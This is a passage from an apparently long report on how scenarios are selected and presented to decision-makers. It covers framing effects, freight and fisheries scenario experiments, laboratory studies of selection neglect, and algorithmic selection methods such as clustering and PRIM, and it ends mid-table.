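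The size of the framing effect also depends on how close the options are. The disease problem is designed so that both programmes save the same number of people on average. With the square-root values used earlier, the wording changes the choice only if the certain programme saves between 67 and 333 of the 600 people. If it saves 400, it is the preferred option in both versions. Many policy choices aren't that close, so the 39-point gap among politicians is a poor guide to how often a reworded briefing would change a real decision.

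Nearly all of these choices were also hypothetical, and respondents made them once, with nobody arguing the other side. There is better evidence that framing can affect decisions outside the laboratory. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Monika Bütler and Michel Maréchal that found framing effects in a real Swiss referendum. They also cite a 1993 study by Deborah Frisch, in which framing affected even people who agreed, on reflection, that they should treat the two versions alike. But these studies looked at voters and experimental participants, whereas a minister usually hears from several departments and lobby groups, and rivals have good reason to present the omitted framing.

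## Giving planners scenarios and measuring what changes: freight and fisheries

A group of American freight experts spent a day working with scenarios and judging investments that public agencies were considering, whereas the politicians and officials in the framing experiments mostly spent a few minutes on invented problems.

Tests like this are rare. By 1981, 38% of Fortune 1000 companies said they used scenarios. But *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three experiments on whether scenarios influence managers' judgment, and the participants in all three were students. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* (Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues, 2023) cites a count of 23 methods for creating scenarios and notes that researchers have tested few of them.

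### A day with one scenario

The workshops were part of Future Freight Flows, a project to help agencies plan roads, railways and ports 30 years ahead. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi, 2016) describes how the team drafted 12 short scenarios with managers' help. The team then surveyed planners and freight companies to find the main uncertainties, and built four full scenarios around them.

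The host agencies were Washington State's transportation department, an ocean port and the US Department of Transportation. The organisers picked participants for their knowledge of the region, including owners of freight carriers, transport executives from large companies and government planners. Each host told them it would consider their views in its planning.

A few days before each of the first two workshops, the experts said whether the agency should make each proposed investment and how confident they were. The researchers then sorted them by type of employer and randomly assigned each to one of three or four scenarios, with 10 to 15 people per scenario. The experts read a brochure about their scenario. At the workshop, they watched a fictional newscast from November 2037 and discussed what that world would mean for freight.

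Each expert then used poker chips to divide 100 points among the investments according to how useful each investment would be in that scenario, and vetoed one to three as wasteful. The experts answered the original two questions again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, the groups explained their votes, and the experts answered the questions a third time.

At the port, the researchers could compare 404 judgments made before the workshop with those made after one scenario, and 288 (71%) had changed. A judgment became more favourable if the expert switched from no to yes, grew more confident in a yes, or grew less confident in a no.

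| Investment, as rated for the expert's own scenario | Changed judgments | More favourable | Less favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 62 | 39 (63%) | 23 (37%) |
| Wasteful | 70 | 22 (31%) | 48 (69%) |
| Neither | 156 | 75 (48%) | 81 (52%) |
| All | 288 | 136 (47%) | 152 (53%) |

So experts tended to move towards investments that suited the scenario they had read and away from those that didn't, but about a third of the changes on useful and wasteful investments went the other way. Phadnis and colleagues report similar results from Washington State.

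Experts who started out certain were less likely to change their judgments. At the port, experts changed 19 of the 52 judgments they had made with complete certainty, compared with about three quarters of the rest. Part of that gap may come from the scale, because someone already certain of a yes can't become more favourable.

An anecdote about the delivery company UPS fits this pattern. UPS considered four scenarios before it bought Mail Boxes Etc., a chain of more than 3,500 shops, in 2001. According to Phadnis and colleagues, one of the four, a deregulated global market called "Brave New World", convinced the managers to invest in shops, though nobody knows what they would have bought without it.

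### What can a study without a control group show?

The agencies wanted every expert's advice, so the researchers couldn't have a control group that spent the day without scenarios. So nobody knows how many of the 288 judgments would have changed anyway. People often answer the same question differently a few days later, and a morning of talking to other experts could change their minds even without a scenario.

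Random assignment still allows a narrower conclusion. Suppose support for a rail line rises by 10 points in the group that read one scenario and falls by 5 in the group that read another. Simply reconsidering the question might have raised support by 3 points in both groups, in which case the scenarios' own effects were +7 and −8. The gap between the groups is 15 points whatever the size of that shared change. Because assignment was random, the groups should have started with similar views, so the difference in what they read is a likely cause of the gap.

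But each scenario had its own room, so a persuasive person in one room could also have produced such a gap. The published analysis also compares changes on the "useful" and "wasteful" investments with the average change, rather than comparing the groups investment by investment. Those labels come from the experts' own votes that morning, and an expert who has just vetoed a rail line may mark it down in the next questionnaire to be consistent. Asking outsiders to label the investments would have made the test cleaner.

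The statistics also look somewhat weaker than reported. Phadnis and colleagues put the probability of getting these results by chance below 1 in 1,000 for both kinds of investment. A standard binomial test on their counts gives a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200. Even this test assumes the judgments are independent, although a few dozen people made all of them. The direction of the effect is believable, particularly because it appeared in two workshops with different questionnaires, but its size is uncertain.

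The study also doesn't show how long the effect lasts. The experts studied one scenario closely, then saw the others more briefly in the afternoon. The afternoon results cover confidence and flexibility, not whether experts still leaned towards their first scenario after seeing the rest. This matters for briefings in which an official reads one scenario in full and the others in a summary table.

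### Do several scenarios make people less confident?

Seeing several futures did not, on average, make experts in the freight workshops less confident, though people who promote scenarios often argue that it cures overconfidence. At the port, experts' average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after they had seen all the scenarios, on a scale from 0.5 (a coin toss) to 1 (certainty). In Washington State, experts gave 158 of 343 judgments the highest level of confidence before the workshop and 157 afterwards.

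Individual judgments changed more than those averages suggest. In Washington, 51 judgments dropped from the highest level and 50 others rose to it. Five experts who had been highly confident about investing in cargo airports became less sure or turned against the idea, while six became highly confident about investing in waterways on the Columbia and Snake rivers. The share of judgments in favour of investing also fell, from 80% to 73%, though without a control group it's hard to know why.

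Earlier experiments disagreed about whether scenarios make forecasters more or less confident. Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had business students forecast quantities such as profit margins or market share and give a range around each forecast. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios, which suggests they had become less certain. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, gave 186 people zero, one or two scenarios and asked for forecasts covering the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios didn't make people less confident than reading one.

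Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only Kuhn and Sniezek had a control group, or because Schoemaker's students knew more about their topics. The results may also differ because the experiments measured different things. Someone can give a very wide range for next year's sales and feel sure that the range is right. Kuhn and Sniezek separate confidence from uncertainty for this reason, and found that the number and type of scenarios did affect people's uncertainty. The freight researchers measured a third thing, confidence in a recommendation. A planner could become less sure about the future but more sure that a port needs deepening, if deepening looks useful in every scenario.

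Researchers still disagree about how to compare these studies. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues described the freight studies as not replicating Schoemaker's result, and Schoemaker complained that they had presented the two as opposites. In a reply to critics, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) defend their description, arguing that saying a study did not replicate a result is a weaker claim than saying it found the reverse.

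*When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) reports a later experiment that did have a control group, and it suggests that a best case and a worst case may not balance each other out. In the experiment, 68 business students saw 20 weeks of sales for six invented products. Sales varied randomly around 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for week 21. Some students also received an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in either mild or strong terms.

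Students without scenarios missed the best forecast by 17 units on average, while those with scenarios missed it by 23 or 24. Goodwin and colleagues suspect that students trusted whichever scenario agreed with the latest week's sales and discounted the other, so a good week made the optimistic scenario seem right. The scenarios didn't reduce overconfidence either. Sales typically varied by 12.5 units for half the products and 25 for the rest, but students' answers implied a variation of about 5 units without scenarios and 5 or 6 with them.

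The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because sales had no trend and any story about rising or falling demand was bound to mislead. Real markets do shift, but a minister who reads a high and a low scenario for oil prices just after a price spike might well be misled in the same way.

Seeing one scenario can also change how people judge another. In two experiments reported in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019), people forecast product demand or a stock index assuming that a best or worst case came true. They made more extreme forecasts for a scenario, and were more confident in them, when they had also seen its opposite. The second scenario describes a different future, so it shouldn't affect what follows from the first. A selector could therefore make a high-emissions scenario seem more severe just by putting a very low-emissions one beside it.

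### Scenarios as a remedy for framing

When pairs of British aid economists discussed the disease problem, the framing effect stayed about the same, but scenario planning may reduce it. In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, found that the method reduced framing bias and improved decision quality more than traditional strategy tools did. This may be because working through several futures makes people consider both losses and gains, whichever the original wording stressed.

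The evidence on decision quality is weaker than it sounds because, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions. The finding on framing also comes from students who did scenario planning as an exercise. An official who spends ten minutes reading four finished scenarios does much less work than those students did, and may get much less protection against framing.

Some evidence suggests that scenarios can also make people less attached to an existing strategy. *Overcoming strategic persistence* used a business simulation in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Imagining several futures helped them switch, partly by making them believe in a new strategy, but the benefit depended on how well they had done before.

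But asking officials to write their own scenarios doesn't remove the influence of whoever assembles the background reading. In a series of studies with managers, executives and postgraduates, *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* found that exposure to real but one-sided views of the business environment could dramatically change the scenarios participants then developed.

### From fixed projects to flexible funding

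The federal freight workshop tested whether scenarios change the kind of plan experts prefer. 27 experts recommended one of four ways to spend money on each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The least flexible was to build specific projects immediately. More flexible options set money aside for a region or a type of infrastructure and left the choice of projects for later.

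| Strategy | Before the workshop | After all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least flexible) | 229 (65%) | 176 (50%) |
| 2 | 53 (15%) | 54 (15%) |
| 3 | 43 (12%) | 81 (23%) |
| 4 (most flexible) | 26 (7%) | 40 (11%) |

This shift makes sense, because if a project is valuable in one scenario and wasteful in another, there is good reason to wait before committing money. But the missing control group is a bigger problem here, because the researchers compared the same people before and after, not randomly assigned groups. The questionnaire also pointed out how flexible each strategy was. After a day of hearing that the future is uncertain, experts could easily have guessed which answer the organisers would find sensible.

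Half the recommendations were still for the least flexible strategy. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such bad shape that building couldn't wait. Or one day of scenarios may have a limited effect.

### Managing a fishery with scenarios or forecasts

The fisheries experiment provides better evidence that scenarios can lead to more robust choices, because it compared randomly assigned groups. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a policy for managing a fishery when it was uncertain how the fish stock would respond. One group used a computer tool that displayed several scenarios, and the other used a version that displayed forecasts with probabilities.

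Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, gave more detail in a talk reported in *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023). Of the 79 possible policies, 18 had a relatively high expected value. The researchers had designed five of those 18 to be robust, meaning that they performed well across a wide range of futures. Someone picking at random from the 18 would therefore choose a robust policy 28% of the time.

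Both groups explored the policies in similar ways and were equally good at finding ones with high expected value. But the scenario group chose robust policies significantly more often, and this seems to be largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to agree that they had pictured a single future and planned for it. Only the forecast group had explicit probabilities, which didn't appear to help them.

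According to the Center for Research on Environmental Decisions' project description, *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, the researchers originally expected scenarios to help people discover an adaptive policy that wasn't among their initial options. In the end, the two groups searched in similar ways but differed in what they chose.

An invented example shows how the display could change the choice. Suppose a fishery can have a fixed catch limit or one that managers adjust every year, and the fish stock is equally likely to be in any of three states. The numbers are the benefits of each policy.

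| Policy | Poor stock | Middling stock | Good stock | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 20 | 60 | 100 | 60 |
| Adjustable limit | 45 | 58 | 74 | 59 |

Readers who see only the averages will slightly prefer the fixed limit. If they see the three futures separately, they will notice that the fixed limit does badly when the stock is poor, and may decide that avoiding that is worth giving up one point on average.

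Leaving out the poor-stock scenario would favour the fixed limit, much as a narrow range of demand favoured the fixed airport plan. The fixed limit would then have both the better average (80 against 66) and the better worst case (60 against 58), so even a cautious reader would choose it. Seeing several scenarios helped people in the fisheries experiment because the researchers had included the bad ones.

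Selectors could also push decisions the other way by including a terrible but extremely unlikely future. Parker warns that a vivid story can seem more probable because it is easier to imagine, and that showing rare cases alongside common ones can make them seem equally likely. People also tend to judge a combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, although it can't be. A "hot, urbanised future" may therefore seem more probable than a "hot future", and a selector who writes one scenario in more detail than the others may give it extra weight. Parker said he was tentative about these risks because researchers have hardly studied them in people who use scenarios.

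## Experiments on whether people allow for what was left out

A selector who leaves out the bad futures, as in the fishery example, can sway a decision less if readers allow for the omission. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have tested whether people do this, mostly with dice, coloured balls and hidden numbers instead of scenarios.

### Naive and sophisticated readers

A naive reader treats the scenarios shown as if nobody had selected them, and judges how likely a conclusion is given that these scenarios came up. A sophisticated reader knows the selection rule and corrects for it by judging how likely the conclusion is given that the selector chose to show them.

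Take the engineer who shows the mayor four futures in which the flood barrier holds. Suppose the mayor starts out thinking the barrier is equally likely to be strong (it holds in 90% of futures) or weak (it holds in 50%). If the four futures were a random draw, the chance of four successes would be 0.9⁴, or 0.656, for a strong barrier and 0.5⁴, or 0.063, for a weak one. A naive mayor therefore concludes:

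P(strong | four random futures all hold) = 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.063) ≈ 0.91

A sophisticated mayor knows that this engineer only ever shows successes. She has 1,000 futures to pick from, so she could find four successes even for a weak barrier, and the briefing would look the same either way:

P(strong | the engineer chose to show four successes) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

He learns nothing from the four futures and stays at 50%. Selection neglect accounts for the 41-point difference between the two mayors' estimates. Most people are probably somewhere in between, but the two extremes are useful benchmarks. Economists also use them to model algorithms that highlight information.

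### Why hiding bad news should fail

According to a well-known argument in economics, people with something to hide can't gain by keeping quiet, because readers will assume the worst. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) traces the argument to several economists, including Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who each published a version in 1981.

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2 or 3, each equally likely. The seller knows which, and can either publish a genuine test result or say nothing. Buyers pay what they think the product is worth. If every seller said nothing, buyers would expect the average quality, which is 2. A seller with quality 3 would do better by publishing. Once those sellers publish, buyers know that a silent seller has quality 1 or 2 and expect 1.5, so sellers with quality 2 publish as well. Only sellers with quality 1 are left, so buyers take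 silence to mean that the quality is 1. Economists call this process unravelling.

It needs several things to be true:

- Readers know that the sender has the information.
- The sender can withhold the truth but can't lie.
- Disclosure costs little or nothing.
- Readers know which way the sender wants to push them.
- Readers draw the right conclusion from silence, and senders expect them to.

Naive readers violate the last of these conditions, but withholding can work even on sophisticated readers if the first condition fails. Suppose half of all sellers never tested their product. Tested sellers with a 3 or a 2 still publish. The silent group consists of the untested sellers, whose average quality is 2, and the tested sellers with a 1. There are three times as many untested sellers, so the group's average quality is 1.75. A seller who knows the product is a 1 can therefore gain 0.75 by staying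 silent, even though the buyers have reasoned perfectly.

A mayor who doesn't know whether the engineer tested the barrier against a storm surge is in the same position as those buyers. He also expects her to leave out most of what she has, because nobody wants a briefing with 1,000 futures, so he has no particular reason to find an omission suspicious. Jin and colleagues cite theoretical work from 1985 in which sellers exploit buyers' uncertainty about whether a product was tested, by avoiding tests so that nobody can ask for the results. An agency could similarly decide not to run a scenario.

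### Guessing what silence means

Jin and colleagues tested the argument with a game that met all its conditions except possibly the last. At a Harvard Business School laboratory, 324 people played 45 rounds in pairs. In each round, the sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or withheld it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, senders earned more for higher guesses, and everyone knew this.

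Unravelling predicts that senders will report everything from 2 upwards. Senders actually reported about 95% of 4s and 5s and more than 80% of 3s, but only 44.5% of 2s and 11% of 1s. Hiding a 2 was a good decision because, when the sender reported nothing, receivers who got no feedback guessed between 2.2 and 2.3 on average. Those guesses were too high, since the reporting rates imply that the hidden numbers averaged about 1.7.

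When senders stayed silent, these receivers made a little over half of the correction they should have. If they had drawn no conclusion from the silence, they would have guessed 3, the average of all five numbers. When asked what senders did, they estimated that about 27% had reported their 2s, but the true figure was over 40%.

Jin and colleagues then tested what would help receivers guess better. Playing both roles didn't help, although many people who seemed naive as receivers had shrewdly hidden low numbers as senders. Receivers' losses were proportionally similar when the stakes were ten times higher. After the 45 rounds, some players saw how often senders had reported each number, but their guesses over five more rounds didn't significantly improve.

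Telling players the true number after every round did work. By the last 15 rounds, receivers who got this feedback had almost stopped guessing too high. Similar feedback may help people judge products they buy and use every week, such as breakfast cereal, but an official who reads a scenario for 2070 won't learn the true number in time to do better with the next briefing.

### Averaging what is on the screen

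In the Harvard game, receivers had to work out how senders would behave. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) removed that difficulty by having a computer choose what to show and telling participants the exact rule it used.

The computer drew six numbers from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, each equally likely on every draw. The participant had to estimate the average of the six. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them every remaining number on the side they had guessed, adding some from the other side if needed to make at least three. A participant who had guessed "high" therefore knew that any missing number was 50, 70 or 90, which average 70.

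In one task the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 50 and 90. Participants who started with the 150 and guessed "high" ended up seeing the first four, which average 130. The correct estimate fills in 70 for each of the two missing numbers:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

The median answer was 110 in the control group, which saw the 70s on the screen, and 120 among people who had to supply the 70s themselves.

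Enke scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 1 (the plain average of the visible numbers). Scores averaged about 0.5 but varied widely between people. Of 224 participants in three versions of the task, about a third were close to correct, and 51 followed the plain average almost exactly. Many of the others were inconsistent from one task to the next. Among participants with a stable method, 87% corrected either fully or not at all.

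Most of the evidence suggests that the others never thought of making the correction, rather than that they found it too hard. When Enke asked participants directly for the average of numbers known to be all above or all below 100, almost 80% got it right. In another version, the computer picked the numbers to show at random, so there was no slant to correct, and many people still ignored the ones they couldn't see.

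Complexity made the neglect worse. In two versions of the task, participants who had guessed "high" could work out that every missing number was exactly 70. The high numbers were all 130 in the simple version, and awkward values such as 104, 128 and 148 in the complex one. Correcting for the missing numbers was equally easy in both, but neglect was between a quarter and a third of a point higher in the complex version. Enke suggests that people busy with arithmetic have less attention left for what isn't on the screen. A briefing full of detailed tables might have the same effect.

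A one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers not shown reduced the average score from 0.5 to 0.3. Feedback, which had worked at Harvard, had no effect here, perhaps because participants received it on only six tasks.

### The car that won't start

People might notice a gap more easily in a subject they know than in a set of meaningless numbers they are asked to average on a screen. The classic test of this used a fault tree, a branching diagram of the things that can make a system fail. In *Fault trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Some versions left out whole branches, but every version had a catch-all branch for other problems.

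Suppose the missing branches account for 40 of every 100 failures and the catch-all branch normally accounts for 5. Without them, a careful reader should assign 45 failures to the catch-all. People raised their estimate for the catch-all by far too little, and car mechanics did much the same. Fischhoff and colleagues called people "quite insensitive" to what the tree left out.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested three explanations for this result: that people can't easily think of the missing causes, that they are unsure which problems belong in which branch, and that they trust whoever drew the tree to have included what matters. Such trust isn't obviously a mistake, because a reader who believes that an expert included every important cause should give the catch-all a low number. Officials have similar grounds for trusting a set of scenarios from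 a respected panel, and their trust makes an omission more effective at steering their decisions.

The 1978 experiments also found that a branch seemed more important when the researchers split it into two. If scenarios work the same way, whoever chooses them can give one kind of future more weight by presenting it as two scenarios. For example, three of the climate panel's six illustrative scenarios of 2000 were versions of the A1 storyline, though nobody has tested whether that made an A1 world seem more likely.

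### Does it help to know the selection rule?

If selection neglect comes from not knowing the selection rule, telling people the rule should correct it. Two sets of experiments seem to have produced opposite results on whether it does.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each of 186 students in Valencia a virtual urn of 100 balls, of which 10, 40 or 60 were red. The computer drew five balls in each of ten rounds, putting each one back. It showed the student every red ball drawn but only one in ten of the blue ones, and the student guessed how many red balls the urn held.

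An urn with 40 reds produces about 20 red draws and 30 blue ones over the ten rounds. The student sees the 20 reds and about three of the blues, so the urn looks 87% red. A student who knows the rule only has to divide the 20 reds by the 50 draws to get the right answer, 40%.

One group of 62 knew the exact rule, a second was warned only that some draws were hidden, and a third knew neither. The three kinds of urn were equally likely, so about a third of the guesses should have been 60. The group that knew the rule guessed 60 in 31% of rounds. The warned group did so in 53% and the third group in 57%, and the difference between those two was not significant.

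The students who didn't know the rule had a good clue that something was wrong, because they often saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. But they grew more confident as the rounds went on, and were about as confident as the students who knew the rule. Studying statistics made no clear difference.

*Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) found that people failed to allow for what was left out even when they had a full description of the process. In a laboratory experiment in Berlin, 192 people decided whether to invest in projects that succeeded if three ten-sided dice added up to at least 22. Investing cost €1 and a success paid €3.40, so it was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 29%. Each investor saw one die and could look up how past projects with the same value on that die had turned out. The record included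 only projects that other people had chosen to invest in, usually after seeing a different die.

Suppose an investor sees an 8. The project then succeeds only if the other two dice add up to at least 14, which happens 28% of the time, so the investor should decline. But if the other people invested only when their own die showed 6 or more, the record includes only those projects, and 50% of the ones with an 8 succeeded. A naive investor would therefore expect to earn €1.70 for every €1 invested.

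Someone who calculated perfectly would invest only on a 9 or a 10, or 20% of the time. In the last five rounds, people who saw the outcomes of all projects, including those nobody had invested in, invested 28% of the time. People whose record left out the projects nobody had invested in did so 36% of the time. That rate rose to about 42% when a computer that invested only in winners contributed to the record, because its better decisions made the record more misleading.

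A second experiment, with 1,000 people online, estimated how naive each person was. Participants played a one-round version of the game and chose between lotteries, some with the true odds and others with the odds a naive reader would infer from the record. In the main version, about 80% of 202 people invested as if they were at least partly naive, and 3% exactly matched their own choices in the lotteries with the true odds. The 80% figure probably overstates selection neglect, because people also invested too much in this game when they had no record to look at, perhaps because some of them misjudged the dice.

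The difference between these results makes sense once one looks at what each task demanded.

| Experiment | What participants knew | What the correction takes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| López-Pérez and colleagues, exact rule | Which balls the computer hid | One division | No bias on average |
| López-Pérez and colleagues, warning only | That it hid some balls | Guesswork | Strong bias |
| Enke | Which numbers the computer hid | Filling in an average for each missing number | About half of full neglect |
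| Barron and colleagues | How projects succeed and how the record arises | Working out the odds for two unseen dice | Most people at least partly naive |

In Valencia, students could work out the missing data from the rule, because any ball that wasn't a visible red was blue. In Berlin, investors couldn't tell how the missing projects would have performed just from knowing how the record arose. They had to either ignore a convenient table of success rates and work out the odds themselves, or guess how other people had made their decisions and adjust the table. López-Pérez and colleagues also suspect that complexity explains the conflicting results, but they leave the question to further research.

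Some evidence within the studies supports this explanation. Barron and colleagues found less neglect with two dice than with three, although plenty remained. Describing the process also helped somewhat, since people who got no description invested even more. But no experiment here varied both knowledge of the rule and the difficulty of the correction in the same task, and the studies differ in other ways, so the explanation is likely but not proven.

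It also explains why hints had mixed results. Enke's participants already knew the rule and could do the sum, so a reminder was enough for many of them. The warned students in Valencia had no rule to apply. Leading questions didn't help the online investors, probably because the dice problem was still too hard for them after they had thought about it.

This suggests that a rule for choosing scenarios helps readers most when they can calculate with it. An official can correct for a rule like "the top scenario from each quarter of the range" with one subtraction, but she has no number to subtract when a panel prefers relevant pathways that fit a storyline.

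### From the laboratory to a briefing

Most of these people worked alone for small sums, and Enke's participants spent less than a minute on each task. They couldn't question whoever had chosen the information. An official who doubts a set of scenarios can have staff ask the modellers what else they ran, and so doesn't need to estimate what is missing. This could make neglect of omitted information much rarer in government than in a laboratory.

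But somebody has to think of asking for what was left out, and in the experiments people mostly didn't. The students in Valencia who had been misled were as confident as those who hadn't, and confident people have little reason to ask for more. In an earlier version of his experiment, Enke also showed participants the answers of two others who had received the same selected numbers, and few changed their minds.

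Evidence from outside the laboratory varies in quality but supports the same conclusion. López-Pérez and colleagues cite a 2009 study of investment fund advertisements by Jonathan Koehler and Molly Mercer. Companies advertised their better-performing funds, but both experts and novices responded as if the companies had picked the funds at random. Jin and colleagues cite research finding that film studios tend to hide weaker films from critics until release day and that audiences don't fully account for this. Investors and filmgoers can usually look up what the sellers left out.

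The climate researchers who took RCP8.5 for "business as usual" could also have looked up the lower no-policy scenarios. They were specialists and had years to do it, which is a reason to doubt that access to the full pool of scenarios is enough. But they were reading the scenario set to do their own research, and nobody in that process had the job of challenging the selection. None of these experiments tested a team whose members had that job.

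## Computer methods for choosing a small set from thousands

When the IPCC's experts used their judgment to narrow 1,202 scenarios to seven, outsiders couldn't repeat the process. A computer that follows a written rule picks the same or nearly the same scenarios every time, so a critic can repeat the selection, change one setting and see how the result changes. Auditors could also use this repeatability to test an AI selector.

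Guivarch, Lempert and Trutnevyte (2017) similarly complain in *Scenario techniques for energy and environmental research* that groups who write scenarios by hand rarely state their assumptions, so other groups can't reproduce the results. Some of the newer methods the paper surveys search for scenarios that cover the range of possible futures, and others for scenarios in which a proposed policy fails.

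### Spanning a range or finding typical cases

The simplest rule sorts the pool by one quantity and shows the lowest scenario, the highest and one or more in between. In practice, the rule often has several steps. *Selecting representative climate models for climate change impact studies* (Lutz, ter Maat and colleagues, 2016) describes a three-step method for choosing climate models, applied to the Indus, Ganges and Brahmaputra river basins. The method first selects models that span the projected changes in average climate, then narrows the choice by projected changes in extremes, and finally checks how well the remaining models simulate the past. A model that simulates the past very well can therefore be dropped before anyone checks how well it does so.

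Clustering looks for typical cases instead. The analyst describes each scenario with a few numbers and decides how many groups to make. A common version of the program then works like this:

1. It picks a provisional centre for each group.
2. It assigns every scenario to the nearest centre.
3. It moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes.
4. It shows the scenario closest to the centre of each group.

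The result depends on which features of the scenarios are compared. The IPCC grouped its scenarios by warming. *An exploration and evaluation framework for climate change mitigation scenarios* (Beath, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing them on feasibility and desirability, which could put the same scenarios into different groups. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) groups whole curves over time, using a model of a fictional protest movement. Comparing only the final numbers would treat two runs of that model as alike if they ended with the same number of protesters, even if only one had passed through a violent peak.

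The size of a group isn't good evidence of how likely its future is. Guivarch and colleagues describe a study of stormwater management in Melbourne that generated very many pathways and sorted them into a few types. Changing the input scenario changed how often each type appeared, but not the types themselves. That is a reason to show one scenario per group, whatever the group's size. But clustering tends to hide rare extremes, because a lone extreme scenario often ends up at the edge of a bigger group rather than at its centre.

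### Maximising diversity

A set can lack diversity because all its scenarios are close together, or because it is extreme in one direction and cautious in the others. Diversity rules guard against both by measuring the distance between every pair of scenarios and searching for the set with the highest score. Eker and Kwakkel (2017), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, use a score they take from Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*:

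Diversity = (1 − w) × (smallest distance between any two scenarios) + w × (average distance between all pairs)

The analyst chooses w, the weight on the average distance, between 0 and 1. Suppose the set has four scenarios on a scale from 0 to 100. If two are at 0 and two at 100, the average distance between scenarios is 66.7 and the smallest distance is 0. If the four are evenly spaced, the average is 55.6 and the smallest is 33.3. With w at 0.5, the evenly spaced set scores higher, 44.4 to 33.3. With w above 0.75, the set with scenarios only at 0 and 100 scores higher, and readers see the best and worst cases twice each with nothing in between.

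Checking every possible set quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 41 billion ways to choose four scenarios from 1,000. Eker and Kwakkel therefore filtered the pool before they searched it. Using the same imaginary polluted lake as McPhail and colleagues, they kept only the scenarios in which every outcome was worse than its median. Plans designed for the selected scenarios were more robust and offered a wider variety of trade-offs than plans designed for a single reference scenario.

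Eker and Kwakkel don't recommend the median as a general threshold. One problem is that half the pool always falls on the worse side of it, even if every outcome is acceptable.

Some projects combine software with a vote. Guivarch and colleagues describe a project on food and climate in Southeast Asia whose organisers used systematic methods to remove implausible combinations and find diverse sets of scenarios. Participants also voted on the selection, to give them a sense of ownership. Voting may make officials more willing to use the scenarios, but participants could reject a future because they don't want to think about it.

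### Searching for the conditions in which a policy fails

Scenario discovery automates the search for what model runs have in common when a policy does badly. Lempert and colleagues had proposed this step as an alternative to probabilities. Researchers at RAND developed scenario discovery in the 2000s, and *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applied it to water management in California. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes how the analyst marks the runs of interest, often those in which the policy misses a target, and an algorithm searches for the input conditions that lead to them. The resulting scenario is a short list of conditions, such as "the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres", that covers many runs.

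The most widely used algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method, or PRIM. It treats each run as a point in a space with one axis for each uncertain input, and starts with a box around all the points. At each step it tries cutting a thin slice off each side of the box (18 possible cuts with nine inputs), and makes the cut that most raises the concentration of failures inside. The method is "patient" because it removes only a little at a time. After the cutting, it tests whether putting some slices back would improve the box. The analyst can then choose from the whole series of boxes.

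Two measures guide that choice:

Coverage = failures inside the box ÷ all failures

Density = failures inside the box ÷ all runs inside the box

The engineer's flood barrier failed in 100 of 1,000 futures. Suppose PRIM finds a box containing the 200 futures in which the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres, and the barrier fails in 80 of them. Coverage is 80% and density is 40%. Adding the condition that river floods also get worse might shrink the box to 75 futures with 60 failures, lowering coverage to 60% and raising density to 80%.

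Choosing which box to show the mayor involves a trade-off. The larger one covers most of the failures, but the barrier holds in most of the futures it describes. The smaller one is a much stronger warning, but omits 40 of the 100 failures. In the slides *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, Bryant (2009) writes that "no all-purpose objective function exists", meaning that no formula gives the right trade-off for every case.

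Analysts also want a box they can explain, which they usually judge by counting its conditions. Ter Horst and colleagues cite advice to use at most three or four scenarios, each built on two or three uncertainties. This limit is based on how much readers can absorb, and a policy may have more ways to fail than those scenarios cover.

### Four boxes from the same data

*Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a tutorial for the free software package EMA Workbench, shows how much the analyst decides. It reuses data from a 2010 study by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert. The data cover 882 model runs, of which 89 were of interest, and nine uncertain inputs, mostly about biofuels and oil. The tutorial applies PRIM and also CART, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data in two, like a decision tree.

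| Box | Conditions | Runs inside | Runs of interest inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM, smallest | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
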